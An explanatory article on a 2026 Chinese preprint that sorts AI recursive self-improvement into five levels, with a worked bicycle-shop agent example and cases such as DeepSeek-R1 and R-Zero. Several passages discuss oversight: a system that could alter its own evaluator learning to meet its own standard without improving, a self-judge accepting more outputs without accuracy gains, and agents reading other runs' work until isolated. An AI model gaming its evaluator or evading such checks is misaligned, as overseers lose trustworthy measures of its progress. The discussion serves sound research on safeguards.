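# The five levels of AI recursive self-improvement proposed by Chinese researchers in September 2026

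## What the paper is and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. AI systems already help engineers improve AI, but this is recursive only if some of the gain goes back into improving whatever produces the gains. In September 2026, 35 researchers in China posted a preprint (a paper published before journal review) on how close existing work comes to RSI. They sort self-improving systems into five levels according to how much of the improvement process the AI runs.

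*The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement* lists Yi Duan, Ying Liu and Zirui Tang as its first three authors. The first version appeared on 10 September and a revision followed on 15 September, according to The Rundown AI's newsletter report *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), which names ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab among the authors' institutions. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), adds Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A promotional piece by the Chinese outlet Machine Heart, the only source for who led the work, credits a new group called Theseus Labs and lists the AI company ModelBest among its partners.

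The paper is a survey and a roadmap. It classifies 491 existing papers and describes how AI might take over more of its own development, but does not announce a self-improving model. The Rundown AI adds that sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which examines how well published studies support their claims of self-improvement, likewise cites the preprint alongside roadmaps and formal frameworks.

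### How a model is built and improved

A large language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, these weights produce nonsense. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training shape how the model behaves. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on example answers, then built a second model to predict which answers people prefer and used its scores as a reward for adjusting the weights again. Liu, Feng and colleagues survey many such methods in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), some of which already use the model's own output. In STaR, from 2022, the model writes out chains of reasoning and is then trained on those that reach the correct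 answer. Researchers at Meta observe in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that self-improvement has historically meant this kind of search for better weights without human intervention.

Weights are only part of a working agent. The rest is the harness: the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model. A harness lets the model open files, run programs and keep notes, and anyone who can edit text can change it, with no training run at all. 虎嗅网 gives homely examples. An agent that keeps forgetting the conditions of its experiments can get a better way of recording them, and a tool that keeps failing can get a repaired interface. Liu and colleagues write the agent at version $k$ as

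$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)}; E^{(k)})$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment, meaning the tasks and the conditions under which the agent works.

Developers need a measurement to tell whether a change helped. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model passes if its fix satisfies the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of automation inside the company, which makes the Claude models, reports that scores rose from the low single digits to near full marks in two years. The evaluator is whatever decides if a change stays: a test, a program, another model or a person. A benchmark can be the evaluator, but a score used to select changes is then weaker evidence of how good the selected changes are.

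The remaining part is the improver, which proposes and makes the changes. Liu and colleagues describe one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

Here $X$ is the thing being improved, $\Phi$ is the feedback on how it performed, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver. Their improver includes the evaluator. Chen and colleagues keep the two separate, which seems better because a loop with clever proposals will still accumulate bad changes if its evaluator is unreliable.

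At the leading companies, people and machines still share the work of improving models. Anthropic divides building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It still fell well short of them at choosing goals.

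### Correcting, improving and getting better at improving

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a calendar program. Its first edit fails a test because the new code mishandles 29 February. The agent reads the error message and rewrites the code, which then passes. The code is now better, but the agent has not changed and may well make the same mistake again. Liu and colleagues point out that saving the corrected program does not alter this unless something reusable in the agent changes too. This kind of correction also depends on good feedback. Models that review their own reasoning without an outside signal can fail to fix it or make it worse, so much of the improvement in the calendar program is due to the failing test.

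Suppose an improver then reads the agent's logs and finds that the agent usually stops after running the tests closest to its edit. The improver adds an instruction to the harness to run the whole test suite before finishing. An evaluator tries the changed agent on several dozen other tasks, the pass rate rises, and the instruction stays. This is a lasting improvement, and it could also have been made in the weights through further training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey centred on robots, judges a change by whether it survives a reset of the system and helps in later, independent attempts. Both conditions matter, because an agent can retain an instruction that does nothing or does harm.

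So far the improver itself has not changed. It reads a log, guesses at an instruction and tries it. Suppose the system rewrites that procedure so that the new improver reads two hundred failures together, groups them by cause and works on the most common cause. If the new improver produces a better agent than the old one would have, starting from the same agent with the same budget, then the system has become better at improving. In the second formula, $\mathcal{I}$ replaces $X$. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that permission to edit the improver is not evidence that the edits help.

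The last two are easy to confuse, as the case of the coding agent Cline shows. Its developers had raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 47% to 57% by adjusting the harness by hand. Some months later, an agent applied the same method by itself for 17 hours, at a computing cost of about $50. With a different model, Kimi K3, the number of solved tasks rose from 69 to 79 out of 89, thanks to better retries, loop detection and handling of running processes. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* classes this as bounded self-improvement because the agent changed its harness and kept the changes, but the report on the experiment contains no evidence that the updated system was any better at finding its next change. The gain is still a good return on $50. Many useful systems have an improver that never changes, which is a problem only if their developers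 claim recursion.

### From Good's argument to the programmes of 2026

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes this passage. Good also wrote that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", a sentence that *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) reproduces and the title of the Chinese preprint echoes. He attached the condition that the machine stay under human control, which Turing Post mentions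 but retellings often omit.

Good's argument shows that the machine could design a better one, but not that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion also requires machines to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find, and Good's definition does not establish this. Anthropic lists several things that could stall progress in practice, including limited supplies of chips and electricity and the possibility that more computing power and data may not produce good research judgment. The company thinks a stall is unlikely.

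Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the idea its present name, recursive self-improvement, and a sharper definition. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2007 texts use the term only for self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same period, is the strictest version. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely available for practical changes to modern AI systems, so today's systems try a change and measure the result.

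*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development that can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. This interpretation fits current practice much better than a single program editing itself. But it also makes RSI harder to recognise, because AI doing a growing share of a laboratory's work does not by itself show that each cycle of improvement strengthens the next.

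Companies began to report parts of such a loop in 2025. An earlier Huxiu (虎嗅网) article, *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), starts with AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini models propose algorithms, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best go into the next round. Google used the method on data-centre scheduling, chip design and the training of AI models. In February 2026 OpenAI said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to monitor and debug that model's own training. The article describes the public cases up to July as "partial" or "weak" RSI.

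By the time the preprint came out, RSI was an explicit goal. OpenAI reported on 6 September that it had reached its target of an "automated research intern", a system that writes code, runs experiments and analyses results under human guidance. For each day of human work in its research department, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days (虎嗅网). An OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with people still directing the experiments (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). The Japanese company Sakana AI set up a laboratory dedicated to RSI (Sakana AI, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*). In China, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's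 holy grail*). In the autumn, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called RSI a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence and warned of new risks to human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*).

The best outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's AI development comes from METR, an independent evaluator, in a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that the estimate is wrong. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion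 (2026) accepts both and still concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is under way.

In full RSI, an AI system designs and develops its successor on its own. Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI that it does not yet know how to get there safely, as Turing Post notes. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), gives two reasons for not applying the term to today's systems. People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and the AI judges its own results so poorly that developers have to check its code line by line. The second reason is already weakening. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic, and in a retrospective test it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

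### The authors' motive and the press

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, dated 30 October 2026, reports that the Chinese researchers examined how RSI could help as developing ever more advanced models takes more money and computing power. A system that directed its own training and applied what it learned in each round to the next might need far less human work for each new generation of models.

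Anthropic's figures suggest the hope is reasonable for some kinds of work. In one experiment, two researchers spent about a week studying how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem. They closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In another test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Savings in computing are the most relevant to the paper's concern, because cheaper research labour does not reduce computing costs. An improvement loop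 has to test its candidates, and when the candidate is a new model, each test requires a training run.

Press coverage mostly focused on rivalry and AI development without people, and said little about cost. On 14 September, IBTimes UK's *'The Last AI Built by Humans'* (2026) described Chinese technology firms as racing to build AI that needs no human engineers, although the summary beneath the headline mentioned limited computing power and unsolved safety problems. Four days later, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) promised improvement "without human intervention". Both headlines overstate the paper, which classifies research and leaves room for people to set objectives and veto releases even at the top level. 虎嗅网 was more sardonic. It presented the preprint as part of a new fashion that had displaced talk of artificial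 general intelligence within days, and accused the leading American laboratories of selling fear to secure computing power and capital, and Nvidia of dismissing that fear to protect its chip sales. The Rundown AI cautioned against drawing national comparisons from the paper, which reflects the researchers' own outlook and leaves China's wider tolerance for the risks of RSI unclear.

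## How to decide which of the five levels a system is on

A system's level depends on who makes the decisions in its improvement loop, the repeated cycle of trying tasks, judging the results, changing the system and keeping the changes that pass. It does not depend on how skilled the system is or how much it improves. A mediocre chatbot that reorganises its own improvement process is therefore on a higher level than a highly capable model whose engineers plan every update.

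### What the AI takes over at each level

At Level 1, the AI carries out upgrades that people designed. According to Machine Heart, people choose the tasks, build the test environment and set the update method. The AI can still do a large share of the work. For example, a system that writes ten thousand training examples and runs hundreds of tests is still at Level 1 if it follows a plan that somebody else drew up.

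At Level 2, the AI also plans its improvements. According to The Rundown AI's summary, it diagnoses its weak spots and decides how to fix them. People still choose the tasks it learns from.

At Level 3, the AI decides what experience to seek, meaning which tasks to practise and which data to collect. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this in unfamiliar environments. One agent sets exploration tasks, others attempt them, and another checks the results. The system first gathers varied experience, then targets knowledge gaps and hard cases. In this second stage, it stores each verified lesson before setting the next task, so what it has just learned affects what it practises next.

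A Level 4 system turns feedback from its deployment into lasting changes, according to *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Machine Heart adds that the system does this within limits people set.

At Level 5, the AI improves the improvement process itself. It can change how later rounds search for solutions, evaluate results and organise research. Its successors keep using the changed process, which 爱范儿 makes part of the definition, so a temporary change would not qualify.

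*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot skills written by language models, calls the first three responsibilities "improvement execution, strategy choice and experience acquisition" and the fifth meta-level improvement.

Comparing a system's work with an employee's helps with the lower levels. Anthropic describes a new employee who is given a broken export button to fix, and a more experienced one who hears that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate. These correspond well to Levels 1 and 2. The comparison fails for the most senior staff, who decide what the team should build next quarter, because the scale does not require an AI to choose its own goals at any level. Even when a Level 3 system chooses what to practise, people may still decide what the practice is for.

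### Six questions and the records that answer them

One can apply the definitions by turning them into yes-or-no questions and stopping at the first "no". This requires first deciding what counts as the system and what period to assess. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two rules for robots that work just as well for software. The first is that an outside process, such as a training server or a coding agent, belongs to the system if the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes into what the system retains. The second is that improvement is measured from the system's state at the start of the period of claimed improvement, so engineers' earlier work is not credited to the AI.

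| Question | If the answer is no | Record that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a change outlast the task that prompted it and affect later tasks? | Outside the scale | Saved versions of the weights, prompts, memory and code, plus a run from a fresh start |
| 2. Did an AI carry out the change? | Outside the scale | Edit history showing who or what made each change |
| 3. Did the AI decide what to change and how? | Level 1 | People's instructions from before the run, alongside the AI's diagnosis and proposals |
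| 4. Did the AI decide what experience to learn from? | Level 2 | The origin of each practice task and training example |
| 5. Does the AI turn experience from real use into lasting changes? | Level 3 | Deployment logs linking each change to the interactions behind it |
| 6. Did the AI change how it improves, and did later rounds use the new method? | Level 4 (if yes, Level 5) | Version history of the improver, showing which version ran in each round |

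The answer to the third question is the easiest to exaggerate. Suppose developers give an agent standing instructions to look for arithmetic errors and add worked examples until the errors stop. The agent will then appear to diagnose a weakness and choose a remedy, although its developers chose both. The record therefore has to include every prompt in the harness and anything a person typed during the run.

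Something similar happens with the fourth question when an AI generates its own practice tasks from a template. One way to decide is to ask whether different results would have led to different tasks. If the same tasks would have come up anyway, the template's designers chose the experience and the AI only filled in the details.

An AI's log can also make it look as if the AI devised an idea, such as a repair, that it copied from elsewhere. Bai and colleagues found that their agents, which had command-line access, read the work of other runs when nothing stopped them. In response, the team isolated the agents, audited their sessions and kept a tamper-evident ledger that includes the failures. Recording failures also matters for classification, because a developer who runs a loop twenty times and keeps only the best result has made one of the most important selections in the process.

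### One customer-service agent at all five levels

Suppose a shop that sells bicycles online uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent handles returns badly.

The engineers collect 400 old emails about returns and write a program that marks each answer right or wrong. They tell the agent to write ten versions of its returns instructions, test each on the 400 emails and keep the best. The agent does this overnight and keeps the seventh version. This is Level 1 because, although the agent wrote the text and ran the tests, the engineers had already decided that the instructions were the problem and that rewording them would fix it.

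The engineers then keep the emails and the marking program but stop specifying the fix. The agent reviews its wrong answers and finds that most concern electric bikes, whose batteries the courier refuses to carry. The agent's order-lookup tool does not show whether an order includes a battery, so no rewording could have helped. The agent adds the missing field to the tool. Because it chose what to change and how, it is a Level 2 system.

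Next, the engineers let the agent choose its own practice material, which puts the system on Level 3. The agent finds that only three of the 400 emails concern orders that arrived in two deliveries, too few to tell if it handles them well. It searches the archive for more and gets a second model to play customers whose wheels arrived without the frame. The engineers still decide when a practice session starts and when the result goes live, and the agent that customers deal with doesn't change between sessions.

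At Level 4, the engineers let the live agent keep learning. In March the courier stops collecting on Saturdays, and customers who booked Saturday collections start writing in again. The agent links these emails to its own booking advice. It tests corrected advice in one conversation out of twenty and adopts it everywhere once the repeat emails stop. The engineers allow the agent to change its advice and its lookups but not the maximum refund, and they have set the previous version to return automatically if complaints rise.

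Until now the agent has looked for improvements in the same way. Each night it takes the day's worst conversation, writes one fix and tests it on 50 emails. Its history shows that it later withdrew a third of these fixes, and that nearly all the withdrawn ones dealt with a complaint that only one customer made. So the agent rewrites the nightly procedure. It now waits until a problem has come up five times, writes three competing fixes and tests them on 300 emails. Later rounds use this procedure, and when the shop replaces the underlying model, the new agent uses it too. This puts the system on Level 5, even before anyone has tested which procedure finds better fixes.

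Few real projects would hand over responsibilities in this order. A shop might well let an agent learn from live conversations years before letting it choose what to practise, which would make the agent hard to place on a single scale.

### Different levels for different parts

The bicycle shop's agent might update its advice every day, while its weights change only when engineers order a training run. The advice would then be at Level 4 and the weights at Level 1.

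The developers of an open model for mathematics and web search faced the same difficulty with a different five-level scale, which rates how much of their own research work AI agents can take on. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of work, and the team then agreed on a level for each kind. Two operational kinds, experimentation and deployment, reached Level 4. The design of the model's architecture and of its learning algorithm reached only Level 2, and the other seven kinds reached Level 3. The average is exactly 3, which hides the gap between running experiments and designing the model. The team concluded that autonomy is better described task by task. This seems right for the Chinese preprint's scale too, so a developer who claims a level should name the part it applies to.

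Systems that skip levels are harder to place. Suppose a spam filter retrains every night on the messages users have flagged, using a method its engineers set years ago. The answer to the third question is "no", which puts the filter at Level 1. Yet it also turns feedback from deployment into lasting changes, which is how 爱范儿 describes Level 4. Neither 爱范儿 nor The Rundown AI gives a rule for such cases. Level 1 is the more sensible choice, because a scale of control should not rank a fixed nightly job above a system that designs its own updates.

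Stopping at the first "no" works less well for a laboratory prototype that rewrites its own improver but has never had users. It would stay at Level 3 while doing what Level 5 describes. The preprint assigns published research to Level 5, and much of that research presumably never had real users, so the preprint can hardly have applied the order this strictly. For such a system, giving the answers themselves is more informative, with a "yes" to the sixth question and a "no" to the fifth. Bai and colleagues do roughly this for their robot skills, claiming the first three levels and disclaiming the fifth. Their skills cannot change after release, which also rules out the fourth.

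It can also be unclear which system is improving. 爱范儿 recounts an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches and ended up with some 2,400 training examples, which brought the early version's score on the chosen tests close to that of the finished Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 itself did not improve. The experiment counts as self-improvement only if the system includes both models, as it would under Zhou and colleagues' proposed rule. Including both is reasonable, but it has to be stated, because "self" then refers to a group of models and the software connecting them.

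### The AI proposes and a person approves

A system's level depends on who works out the change, so a requirement for human approval does not by itself lower the level. People can veto releases even at Level 5. If the bicycle shop's agent found the battery problem and wrote the fix, and an engineer read and accepted it, the agent is still at Level 2.

An engineer who only approves or rejects an agent's proposals may still be responsible for the improvement. If the agent produces fifty fixes, nearly all of them useless, and the engineer picks out the good one, the gain is due to the engineer's judgment, even though the agent wrote every fix. The engineer's role can be judged from the approval history, which shows how many proposals the engineer saw for each one accepted, how often the engineer edited them, and how often the agent used the engineer's explanation for a rejection. An engineer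 who accepts 95 proposals out of 100 without edits is exercising a veto, while one who accepts two is part of the improver. The definitions contain no cut-off between these cases, and any precise number would be arbitrary.

A system's level should depend on who makes the decisions that benefit from judgment, not on how many steps are automated. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a framework with three mechanical operators, which synthesise thousands of records and test candidate patches, and four agents, which make comparatively few decisions. People can take over at every decision point, take over only the scheduling, or leave everything to the machine. If a person does the scheduling, nearly all the steps are still automatic. But the agents make the decisions that benefit from judgment, so handing a few of those to a person can give that person a large share of the control.

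Under the framework, people should also do less as evidence accumulates about what works. The same software could therefore reach a higher level over a few months without anybody rewriting it, so a claim about its level needs a date.

### An improver that could change but never does

爱范儿 describes Level 5 as the AI changing the improvement mechanism and its successors using the changed version. By that description, a system is not at Level 5 if it has permission to edit its mechanism but never does, or if the edits it proposes always fail the tests. Its level then depends on the answers to the other questions.

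*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work with images, makes the same distinction on its own scale, reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for agents that revise the mechanism by which they update themselves. Several methods that their developers call recursive are one level lower on that scale, because they reuse improved harnesses or skill libraries while the updater stays fixed. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their study, in which the recursion is over the robot skill and the model that writes the skill keeps the same weights, prompts, tools and diagnostic procedure throughout.

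The level is harder to decide when one model does both jobs. Suppose the model that answers the shop's emails also diagnoses the failures. Training it on better answers changes the weights it also uses for diagnosis, though neither the engineers nor the agent set out to change how it diagnoses failures. This may not count as Level 5. Zhou and colleagues assign a component to the improvement procedure only if it plays no part in ordinary tasks, so they would class this as a change to the agent, not to the improver. 爱范儿 describes the improvement mechanism becoming an object of improvement, which also suggests that Level 5 requires a deliberate change.

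It seems better to require a deliberate change to the improver for Level 5 than to count improvements that are side effects of other training. If side effects counted, almost any system that trained its own improver on anything would reach Level 5, and we would learn very little from the label. There is still a good argument for counting them, because a model that gets better at programming in general will probably get better at programming AI systems, and this may turn out to be the most common route to real recursion. It therefore seems best to test separately whether training has made the improver more effective.

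### Changes that do not last

An agent that corrects only its current answer, like the one that fixed the calendar program, is not on the scale. 爱范儿 calls this mere self-correction, and Bai and colleagues exclude ordinary retries. Chen and colleagues also require that a persistent change affect later tasks, which rules out a note that the agent saves and never reads again.

For a robot, Zhou and colleagues count a change as inherited when the improvement procedure keeps it based on evidence from experience, it survives the episode in which it arose, and later generations start from it unless another update replaces it. A fix that meets these conditions counts as inherited while it is in place, even if the agent withdraws it a month later.

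An agent that runs for weeks without a restart is harder to classify. The bicycle shop's agent might learn on Monday that a warehouse has closed, keep this in its working context and answer correctly until Friday, when a restart erases the information. This seems like more than a correction to a single task, since hundreds of customers benefited, but no later version inherits anything. A restart is a convenient test because engineers can do one at any time, and by that test the agent is not on the scale. However, a developer who counts every later conversation as a new task could place the agent on the scale without misreading the definitions.

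A lasting change counts toward a system's level even if it makes the system worse. The Rundown AI describes the scale as a measure of control over the improvement process, and a system can have full control and use it badly. An agent whose new nightly procedure finds worse fixes than the old one would still be at Level 5 if it kept using that procedure. Zhou and colleagues' definitions, by contrast, require the later system to score higher than the initial one on an independent evaluation.

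### What people keep at Level 5

At the top level, people can still keep the power to set objectives, protect evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases, according to The Rundown AI.

Setting objectives means deciding what counts as better. The shop might want to settle more complaints with the first email without paying more in refunds. The agent is free to reorganise its whole search for improvements, but not to decide that speed matters more than refunds. The boundary is blurry in practice because "settle complaints" leaves a lot open, and an agent that has to work out what counts as settled has already begun to define its objective.

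A Level 5 system can change how it evaluates results and still be subject to protected evaluations if there are two evaluators. Zhou and colleagues place one inside the improvement procedure, where it decides in each round which changes to keep, and the system may modify it. The other is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the system cannot read, train on or alter. The outer evaluator has to judge any change to the inner one, because a system that approved changes to its own evaluator could learn to meet its own standard without getting any better. In the shop, the agent could freely go from 50 test emails to 300, while the engineers kept a separate set of emails on a machine the agent cannot reach.

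People have to extend the outer evaluator as the system encounters new kinds of task, and after that the old scores can't be compared directly with new ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend either retesting earlier versions of the system or comparing all versions on a fixed subset of tasks.

Resources include computing power, money, data and access to other systems. The shop could give its agent a nightly budget and read access to the email archive, but no access to payment records. Such limits also restrict what a Level 5 system can do in practice, because an agent that can run only three experiments a night can make little use of a new method for running three hundred.

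The veto applies at the end, when people decide whether a new version may go into use. It works only if they can tell what has changed and have a working earlier version to return to. It also has to cover the part that distinguishes Level 5, so the engineers have to review the nightly procedure as well as each new version of the agent that answers emails.

The preprint's roadmap allows people to keep these powers at Level 5 but does not require it. 爱范儿 describes a more radical end point in which the AI also sets goals, changes the methods of evaluation and rewrites the underlying logic of improvement. That AI would be at Level 5, and so would the bicycle shop's agent with the engineers holding all four powers.

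## Which levels existing systems and papers were given

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on the scale. According to The Rundown AI, they put 75.4% (about 370 papers) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5, which leaves 18.7% (about 92) for Levels 3 and 4. At Levels 1 and 2, people still choose what the AI learns from.

### How far to trust the count

Classification errors would affect the Level 5 count much more than the majority held by Levels 1 and 2. Those two levels would lose their majority only if at least 125 of the papers in them, about a third, had been placed too low. If the researchers had wrongly put just 3% of the papers that belong at lower levels in Level 5, those errors would account for about 14 of its 29 papers.

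Such mistakes are easy to make because careful readers could disagree about borderline cases, such as an improver that could change but rarely does. The usual safeguard is for two people to classify the same papers separately and publish how often they agree. Neither The Rundown AI nor 爱范儿 mentions such a check, and neither explains how the researchers found the 491 papers or how they handled papers that fit several levels.

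Chen and colleagues documented these steps for their own audit of self-improvement studies. They fixed a search of preprints in October 2026, found 173 records, kept the 114 that met their criteria and coded each from its full text, noting the passage behind each judgment. A person independently coded a random sample, and a third reader settled disagreements. In the full set, 60% of the studies that describe their own systems as RSI reported a test on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing which changes to keep. In the human-coded sample, the figure was 45%. Some of this 15-point gap may be due to chance in which papers were sampled, but the gap is more than twice the preprint's Level 5 share.

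The choice of papers matters at least as much as the coding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, so the 491 are a selection from a larger literature with no clear boundary. Many papers describe training a model on its own attempts at a problem without calling this self-improvement. Including them all could make Level 1 several times larger and shrink Level 5's share, without any change in what the systems can do.

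Some levels are also easier to write papers about. A university group can test a new way of rewriting prompts on a public benchmark in a few weeks, whereas a Level 4 study needs a product with real users. A shortage of Level 4 papers might therefore reflect how few researchers have users more than how hard it is to learn from users. The levels are based only on who controls the loop, so the systems in the 29 papers at the top level may include some that never got better at improving, and only tests can show which.

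### Agent Skills and DeepSeek-R1

The Rundown AI gives totals without individual placements, but the definitions are clear enough to place several well-known systems from their developers' own descriptions.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes extending an agent with skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files. When the agent starts, it loads only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant to the task, the agent reads its main file, which may point to further files. Claude could already interpret PDFs well but had trouble filling in forms, so Anthropic's PDF skill has a separate file of instructions for forms and a small program that lists a form's fields.

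Installing this skill makes Claude better at forms without changing its weights, but people wrote the skill, so the change is not on the scale. Anthropic also recommends asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works. That is Level 1, because a person decides that a skill is the right remedy and Claude then writes it. If the person asks Claude to work out what went wrong and revise the skill, Claude is diagnosing its own weakness and the system is close to Level 2. The level of "Agent Skills" therefore depends on how people use it. Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

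DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better-defined case. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper appeared in January 2025 and later in *Nature*. During training, the model tried different approaches to maths and coding problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Because a program can check the answers to such problems, nobody had to grade the reasoning.

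Many earlier systems used a second model to estimate how good an attempt was. DeepSeek saved the cost of this with group relative policy optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the algorithm compares them with each other. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

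where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

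According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek says the model developed strategies that people had not prescribed, such as checking its own work. A version called R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a maths benchmark, and R1, which had an additional training stage under human supervision, scored 79.8%, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. The additional stage added only about two points on this test, although it was meant to improve the reasoning process more generally.

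This is still Level 1, because people chose the problems, the reward and the method of updating the weights. The model learned to check its work as a result of the training, but it made no decisions about the training. R1 can be counted on the scale because the model produced the attempts that it then learned from, and surveys of self-improvement commonly include methods of this kind. One could argue that it doesn't belong there, since an ordinary optimisation algorithm changed the weights.

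The agent that spent 17 hours adjusting the harness of the coding tool Cline is a good example of Level 2, because the benchmark's designers set the tasks but the agent itself worked out what to change.

### R-Zero and the choice of practice problems

A method like DeepSeek's needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. As the model improves, its old problems become too easy and somebody has to find new ones. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the AI do this. Several of the researchers work at Tencent's AI lab in Seattle and others at American universities.

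R-Zero makes two copies of one base model. The Challenger writes maths questions, and the Solver answers each of them several times. There is no answer key, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as the correct one. If $\hat p$ is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one, the main part of the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

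The Challenger gets the full reward of 1 for a question when half of the Solver's answers agree. The reward falls to 0.2 at 90% agreement and to zero at full agreement, so the Challenger learns to write questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on the questions of medium difficulty, the Challenger adapts to the stronger Solver, and the cycle repeats. Huang and colleagues report on their project page that after three iterations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, had gained an average of 3.81 points on tests outside mathematics. The smaller OctoThinker-3B gained 3.65.

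If the Solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, R-Zero treats that mistake as the correct answer, and the next round of training reinforces it. Chen and colleagues cite a different self-play experiment in which the model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, did not change. R-Zero's gains on outside tests are reassuring because those tests aren't graded against the Solver's own answers.

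A follow-up, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), describes R-Zero as "ungrounded" and presents a system called R-Few. Its Challenger gets a few human-written examples before it writes questions, and its Solver practises on a mixture of human and synthetic problems. R-Few was meant as an improvement, but it gives people slightly more control over the practice material than R-Zero does, so it is if anything a step down on a scale of autonomy. Developers may therefore have good reason to accept less autonomy when they want a better model.

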